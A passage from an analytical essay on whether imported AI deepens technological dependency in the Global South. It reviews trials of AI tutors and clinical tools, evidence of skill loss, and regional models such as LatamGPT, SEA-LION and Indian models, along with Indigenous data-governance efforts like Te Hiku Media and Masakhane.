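An effect of 0.23 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile, a large gain for six weeks. But the comparison students got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from additional time with a teacher. The trial cannot separate this from the effect of Copilot.

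The business trial shows the risk of relying on averages. The owners who were already doing badly may have done worse because they asked about harder problems, for which general advice was of little use. The clinic trial's results on errors are encouraging, but its data on patients are less conclusive, partly because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway.

These results show that foreign AI can bring benefits, but they do not refute the claim that it deepens dependency. Cardoso's point about growth also applies to AI, since a tool can help people and still leave them dependent. The benefit is part of what users would lose if the supplier withdrew the tool. If a product prevents one diagnostic error in six, a clinic has a strong reason to accept a price rise.

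The unequal gains matter for the same reason. If stronger businesses profit from a foreign adviser and weaker ones do not, the people with the most influence will have an interest in keeping that adviser. Cardoso and Faletto saw the same thing among Latin American exporters. But none of the three trials looked for this effect.

### What happens without the tool

The Nigerian students took their final test on paper, so they had learned something they could use without Copilot. But the test came soon after the sessions, and six weeks is too short to show the effects of years of use.

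In Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students maths practice with a plain version of GPT-4, a tutoring version that offered hints instead of answers, or no AI, and then tested them all without AI. During practice, students with the plain version scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the plain version scored 17 per cent lower. Both versions used the same American model, so the difference in harm came from the application built on top of it.

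Experienced workers who use AI may lose skills they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, these doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. A fall of six percentage points is large for a procedure meant to prevent cancer, but this was not a randomised trial, and a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain some of it.

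Results from the clinics in Nairobi hint that using foreign AI need not deepen dependency. As the study went on, clinicians with the tool triggered fewer serious warnings with their first entries for a patient, before seeing its advice. They were apparently learning which mistakes to avoid. The tool was still switched on, however, so they may also have been learning to write notes that didn't trigger warnings.

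This loss of skill does not depend on where the AI comes from. A Polish doctor would presumably lose the same skill by using Polish software. The loss makes one country dependent on another when the people who have lost the skill cannot stop a foreign supplier from withdrawing the tool or raising its price. The Turkish trial shows that withdrawing a tool can leave individuals worse off than if they had never had it. No trial described here tested what happens to a whole clinic, school system or ministry when a tool is withdrawn after years of use.

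### The comparison that is missing

There is good evidence that advanced chips have no substitute, but little evidence that this is true of chatbots. The lack of any say over terms is also documented, in the chip rules and in West African developers' reports about their funders, although customers of many products in America have no say either. The evidence that individuals lose skills consists of one good trial and one suggestive before-and-after study, both from outside Africa. The claims that imported AI is causing African institutions to lose capacity, and that leaving becomes more expensive with use, are plausible inferences, but none of the research described here followed the same organisations for long enough to test them.

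To do so, researchers could give an AI tool to half of a group of similar clinics, chosen at random, and wait two years. They would then switch the tool off for a short period and count errors in every clinic. The numbers here are invented:

| Errors per 100 visits | At the start | After two years | During the switch-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics without the tool | 30 | 29 | 29 |
| Clinics with the tool | 30 | 22 | 34 |

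The tool prevents 7 errors in every 100 visits while it works. When it stops, the clinics that had used it make 5 more errors per 100 visits than those that never did, and this difference is the capacity they have lost. If they had made 29 errors per 100 visits during the switch-off, the same as the clinics that never used the tool, they would have relied on it without losing any skill. At 25, they would have learned something lasting from it.

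Even with that loss, the clinics would make fewer errors overall unless the tool was unavailable more than 58 per cent of the time. A health ministry could reasonably accept that trade-off, but it would still want to know the size of the loss, because that is what it risks whenever it renegotiates the contract.

Switching off a tool that prevents errors would be hard to justify to patients. Researchers could instead study outages, expired contracts and sudden price rises, which happen anyway, as long as they had recorded how the clinics performed beforehand. They would need a third group of clinics, with an equally good tool under local control, to find out whether it matters that the supplier is foreign. They could compare what each group paid, what changes it could get its supplier to make, and how long it took to recover when the service stopped.

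## Whether local models and data control give independence

Some governments and communities have begun to build their own models and data sets without waiting for such evidence. Each project also tests the argument about epistemic colonisation, because it changes some of the five links but not the others. For example, if a model that Indians built and run still gives American answers, foreign ownership cannot be the only cause.

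### How a regional model is made

A developer can train a model from scratch or continue training somebody else's open-weight model. The main difference is the amount of computing required. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. LatamGPT, a model for Latin America, has 70 billion parameters and was further trained on 300 billion tokens (Florez, 2026, *Latam GPT*), which took about 6 × 70 billion × 300 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ operations. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which had been trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Repeating Llama's original training would have taken about 50 times as much computing.

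Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) led the project and released the weights in June 2026. According to the LatamGPT Team's model card (2026), more than 75 institutions helped gather text covering 20 countries. Marca Chile (2026), the country's promotional site, puts the cost at close to $550,000, mainly from the development bank CAF. According to the site, the model works mostly in Spanish and Portuguese, both brought to the region by colonial powers, and Indigenous languages will follow gradually.

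Singapore's SEA-LION models cover Southeast Asia, but Nvidia supplied the starting model, the teacher model and the chips for version 4.8. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports that this version starts from Nvidia's Nemotron 3. The larger of its two sizes was trained on another 33.5 billion tokens of regional-language instructions, translations, reasoning and code. This took 187 hours on 32 Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost only about $18,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, before staff, data and post-training. In post-training, a bigger Nvidia model scored SEA-LION's answers token by token, and SEA-LION was trained to favour what the bigger model would have chosen.

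AI Singapore is not tied to Nvidia's models, however, because it can change the base model from one version of SEA-LION to the next. *OpenSeal* (2026) lists Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen among the bases of earlier versions. But each base comes with its own tokeniser, and Nemotron's splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokeniser did. Brookings' *Latam GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* calls such inherited features "hidden dependencies".

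### What open weights secure

Downloaded model weights keep working even if their maker retires the model or a government restricts access to it, so they give users more independence than a hosted chatbot does. That independence is incomplete, because LatamGPT is still subject to Meta's licence, which Meta can end if a user breaches the terms.

The model also has to run on someone's hardware. At two bytes per parameter, its 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes of memory, too much for one 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100. CENIA developed the first version on Amazon's cloud, according to AFP's *Chile launches Latam-GPT*, published in Dawn. The model now runs on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft will give the project $250,000 in credits for that cloud, to use by February 2027, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). The credits equal nearly half of the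 model's reported development cost, and CENIA can spend them only with Microsoft.

Future training of LatamGPT is due to move to a supercomputer at Chile's University of Tarapacá. Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT navigates the gap between regional aspiration and market realities* puts the university's investment in its computing centre at $10 million, about 18 times the cost of the model. The machines would then be in the region, but their chips would still come from abroad.

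Getting local models into use is a further hurdle. In October 2026, CENIA and Microsoft were still planning case studies in education, public services and health. UlizaLlama, Jacaranda Health's Kiswahili model, has a narrower purpose and already serves expectant mothers in Kenya.

### Indian models and American answers

The fullest test of whether regional models change the default comes from India. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six models built for Indian users (Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra) with six general ones (Mistral 3.1, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma, Aya and GPT-4o). All had between 7 and 24 billion parameters, except GPT-4o, whose size is not public.

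Two of the tests concerned values. When the prompt asked for the answers of "an average human being" and named no country, every Indian model was further from India than the United States was on the map drawn from ten World Values Survey questions. Telling the models to answer as Indians moved the Indian ones only 6 per cent closer to India on average, compared with 20 per cent for the general ones. Under some prompts Sarvam-M was closer to India than the United States is, but Mistral, the model it was built from, was closer still.

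The second test used 94 questions from the Pew Global Attitudes Survey on which Indians and Americans disagree. For each question, the researchers calculated how far a model leaned one way:

lean = (similarity to India − similarity to the US) ÷ (1 − similarity between India and the US)

The result is 1 for a model that matches Indian opinion exactly and −1 for one that matches American opinion exactly. Suppose the two countries' answers have a similarity of 0.5, and a model scores 0.60 against India and 0.71 against the United States. Its lean is −0.11 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = −0.22, the same as Sarvam-M's average. With the questions in the original English, none of the 11 models tested leaned significantly towards India. GPT-4o was left out because the test requires access to a model's internal scores. Putting everything in Hindi shifted the Indian models by only 0.06 on average.

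"American" is only roughly the right word for Sarvam-M's answers. Asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, the model answered "very bad" 98 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent of Americans and 17 per cent of Indians. It is debatable whether a developer should want a model to match the 53 per cent of Indians who called military rule good.

The tests of customs avoid that problem because their questions have right answers. Agarwal and colleagues used 46 multiple-choice questions about India and 20 about the United States to compare four Indian models with general versions of the models they were built from.

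| Starting model → Indian model | Correct on India (%) | Correct on the US (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 |
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 |

With 46 questions, a change of two percentage points is about one question. The significance tests evidently count 120 repetitions of each question as separate evidence, which makes small changes seem more certain than they are. Gajendra clearly did worse on India, and no other model clearly changed.

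Sarvam-M lost more accuracy on 29 stories about Indian etiquette. When the prompt named only the country, it judged 35 per cent of them correctly, compared with 61 per cent for Mistral. For example, it accepted passing the salt with the left hand, which many Indians consider rude.

The last test was a writing experiment with 115 Indians. Twenty-four wrote unaided, 36 had suggestions from GPT-4o, 29 had suggestions from Sarvam-M, and 26 had suggestions from a version of Sarvam-M that was told its users were Indian. The three aided groups' essays were almost equally similar to unaided Indian essays, with average scores of 0.559 for GPT-4o, 0.575 for Sarvam-M and 0.578 for the informed version. Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali as a festival, but 92 per cent of its first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian. When one participant wrote about India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M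 suggested a barbecue. The informed version always began with something Indian, then described it in phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

### Why fluency did not bring alignment

Agarwal and colleagues blame the training data. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra used machine translation to turn English example answers into Indian languages, which teaches a model to give the same answers in Hindi. They had little native text compared with the English text already in the base model. Krutrim-2, which seems to have had no foreign base model, also leaned towards the United States. If so, training from scratch doesn't help when a developer uses much the same web text as everyone else.

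A second possible explanation is that some models follow instructions badly. Most of the tests counted an answer in the wrong format as a mistake, so such a model's score would understate its knowledge of India. That could explain the results for Gajendra, whose scores fell for both countries. It doesn't explain Sarvam-M's results on etiquette, because its score rose by four points on American norms and fell by 26 on Indian ones.

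Studies of other countries found similar gaps. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025), human raters for six countries rated GPT-4o above the national models or equal to the best of them. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) found that most of the local models tested scored below 15 per cent on cultural awareness. Some of those models also scored near chance on general knowledge, so they may have been weak overall.

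Later results are more favourable. The larger SEA-LION model scored higher on culture than the Nvidia model it was built on in all seven languages tested, with Tamil scores rising from 19 to 47 and Indonesian scores from 49 to 68. The smaller version had mixed results, and its Tamil score fell from 10 to 3. AI Singapore designed the tests, which cover knowledge and appropriate behaviour but not the values measured by surveys. The Filipino score also rose by 19 points, although the further pretraining included no dedicated Filipino text. Some of the gains may therefore come from better instruction-following or from the examples used later in training.

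*What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)* (Araujo, 2026) reports an independent evaluation of LatamGPT in Spanish. CHOCLO and Trueque test knowledge of Latin American culture, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | LatamGPT | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO, 104,847 questions | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 |
| Trueque, 500 questions | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 |
| General exam questions | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 |

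Araujo credits the regional data for LatamGPT's lead on CHOCLO. But Llama scored 6.3 points higher than Gemma without those data, so they explain at most 1.9 of the 8.2 points between LatamGPT and Gemma. CENIA produced both LatamGPT and CHOCLO, so the test may favour the model. The loss of 16 points on general questions is much larger than either gain. Araujo suspects that the model forgot old material as it learned new material, but only tests of the unreleased intermediate version could confirm this.

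An earlier version of the analysis, *Local Knowledge at a Price*, asks whether the region should focus on data instead of models. Newer models soon overtake any one model, while a good archive can improve all of them. Focusing on data would suit anyone who mainly wants Latin American knowledge in the world's chatbots, but not a community that wants to decide who uses its knowledge.

### Te Hiku Media and the CARE principles

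Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that runs the language platform Papa Reo, chose to control its own data. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori to read sentences aloud. In ten days, about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech, enough to train a program to transcribe the language. The broadcaster could then use it to transcribe its archive, which includes interviews with elders.

Te Hiku's licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku looks after the recordings for the people they came from and does not claim to own them. Anyone who wants to use the data must ask permission, respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to, and pass the benefits back to Māori. An ordinary open licence would let any company use the recordings to make a product and sell it back to the speakers.

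The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, state the same idea more generally:

- Collective benefit: the people the data come from should gain from their use.
- Authority to control: those people decide how others use the data.
- Responsibility: users must show how their work supports the community.
- Ethics: the community's own values determine what counts as harm.

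They address the gap in individual consent that the Havasupai case exposed. But they are principles, not law, and they don't settle who holds the authority. Te Hiku had an advantage here because it already answered to the *iwi* (tribes) of its region.

Controlling one collection of recordings also doesn't give control over copies held elsewhere. OpenAI's 2022 paper on Whisper, its speech recognition model, lists 1,381 hours of Māori audio gathered from the internet. Some of this may be in another language, since most of the audio labelled Welsh turned out to be English. The broadcaster Te Hiku objected that OpenAI had used the Māori language without its speakers' permission. No licence on Te Hiku's own recordings could have prevented OpenAI from using Māori audio from other sources.

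Withholding data also has a drawback. Perera and colleagues list both the erosion of cultural knowledge and "data-grabbing" among the risks of AI for Indigenous peoples, and reducing one can increase the other. Suppose the web holds 100 pages about a community, ten by its members and 90 by outsiders. If the members take their pages down, a model will still answer questions about them, but only from what outsiders wrote. A community might well accept this to protect a restricted song, but less readily when the pages give its account of a land dispute.

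Te Hiku partly escaped this trade-off by building its own tool. This was feasible because 300 hours of speech is enough to train a transcription program, whereas a general chatbot needs trillions of words, which no small community has. Te Hiku later used Nvidia's software and chips, so it controls the data and the tool but not the technology the tool depends on.

### Building data sets together

Researchers across Africa have organised on a larger scale through Masakhane, a network that began in 2019 and whose name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu. Its members include speakers of African languages who collect and label text, train models and publish the results as co-authors. One of its data sets, MasakhaNER, marks the names of people, places and organisations in news articles in ten languages. In Alatas's terms, the members do the theorising as well as the fact-gathering.

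African Next Voices teams in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages, including Dholuo, Hausa and Tshivenda, on everyday subjects such as farming and health. At 150 words a minute, that is about 81 million words, compared with about 230 billion in LatamGPT's further training. The recordings can therefore help speech recognition a lot, but they cannot by themselves change a large chatbot's default answers.

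Unlike translations of English, such recordings can contain what farmers know in the words they use for it. They can also be made in languages with hardly any text online. But the American Gates Foundation funded the work with a $2.2 million grant, so Hountondji would ask who chose the subjects. And if the data are open, foreign companies with the most chips may profit most from them. In response, researchers at the University of Pretoria helped draft the Nwulite Obodo licence, which gives users in developing countries easier terms than users in rich ones.

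### Varshney's design for many moralities

Most of these projects add languages or facts. Varshney wants communities to be able to change a model's values, and sets four requirements for this: developers must be free to retrain the model, the values must come from the people who will use it, those people must be able to express them in stories or art as well as commands, and the method must be cheap.

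The design relies on adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights. Suppose one layer holds a grid of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, about 67 million in all. An adapter leaves the grid alone and adds the product of two thin grids, 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192. Only those 262,144 numbers need training, about 0.4 per cent of the original. The whole system would work like this:

1. A community supplies its principles, stories or examples.
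2. Engineers turn them into an adapter and put it in a public library.
3. When a user asks something, a program called an orchestrator looks at the context and selects one or more adapters.
4. The community reviews the answers and revises the adapter.

Varshney takes the idea of context from Hindu thought, which separates duties everyone has, such as not harming others, from *viśeṣa-dharma*, the duties of a particular person in a particular situation. Under this distinction, a soldier can believe in non-violence and still fight.

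The first difficulty is deciding who speaks for a community. Someone must choose which stories go into "the Akan adapter", although Wiredu and Gyekye disagreed about what the Akan mean by a person. Varshney acknowledges that the paper's picture of a tolerant Hinduism may be idealised, and that critics point to the oppression of Dalits, whom the caste system places at the bottom. Varshney also notes that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments to justify anti-Muslim laws and vigilantism. Varshney rejects that use, but an open library would have no obvious way to exclude an adapter made by Hindu nationalists.

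Conflicting moralities are even harder to handle. If a widow in Kumasi asks who should keep her late husband's farm, one adapter's answer might favour her while another's favours his nephew. Varshney suggests methods from social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences. These methods need a list of whose preferences count, but the family disagrees about exactly that. The orchestrator would also have to infer that the widow should get Akan answers, though she may have asked a chatbot to hear something else. In experiments by Dierking and colleagues, models trained hard towards one side of a dilemma lost the ability to present the other.

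Local elites could easily gain the most, because a ministry, a university or a rich temple can pay engineers to make an adapter and landless labourers cannot. Varshney recognises that cost and poor access to education could recreate colonial relations inside a decolonial system, but the paper proposes a design without testing it. In a reasonable first trial, widows, elders and young people would each write an adapter, and users would see which one had produced an answer and be able to switch to another.

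### Which links the responses change

| Response | Dependence on suppliers | What models say by default |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of an open-weight model | Falls for the model, much less for chips and cloud | Little change in the Indian tests, some gains in regional knowledge elsewhere |
| Training from scratch | Falls for the model, but needs many more chips | Little change if the text is the same |
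| A community licence with its own tools | Falls for the data and those tools | No change in other companies' models |
| Open collective data sets | Falls only if local developers can use them | Can change in any model whose developer uses them |
| Varshney's adapters | Falls if the base is open and somebody local runs it | Should change, but untested |
| Translating English examples for a foreign company's closed model | No change | No change |

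None of these removes dependence on foreign chips. Bot Populi's *From Pipe Dream to Pipelines* (2026) argues that refusing AI is rarely viable for the Global South, and that independence has to extend to computing, cloud services, energy and trade law. It correctly identifies where the remaining dependence lies, but few countries could afford to take over every layer.

It would be cheaper to keep the knowledge outside the model. Neeruganti elders in Bengaluru could record their advice on the lakes in an archive they control, and an open-weight model could search it when someone asks about a sluice. The elders could correct or delete an entry the same day, which nobody can reliably do once a model has learned it in training. If a better model came out, they could switch and keep the archive. The model might still summarise their advice badly, so they would need to check its answers, and someone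 would have to pay them for that work.
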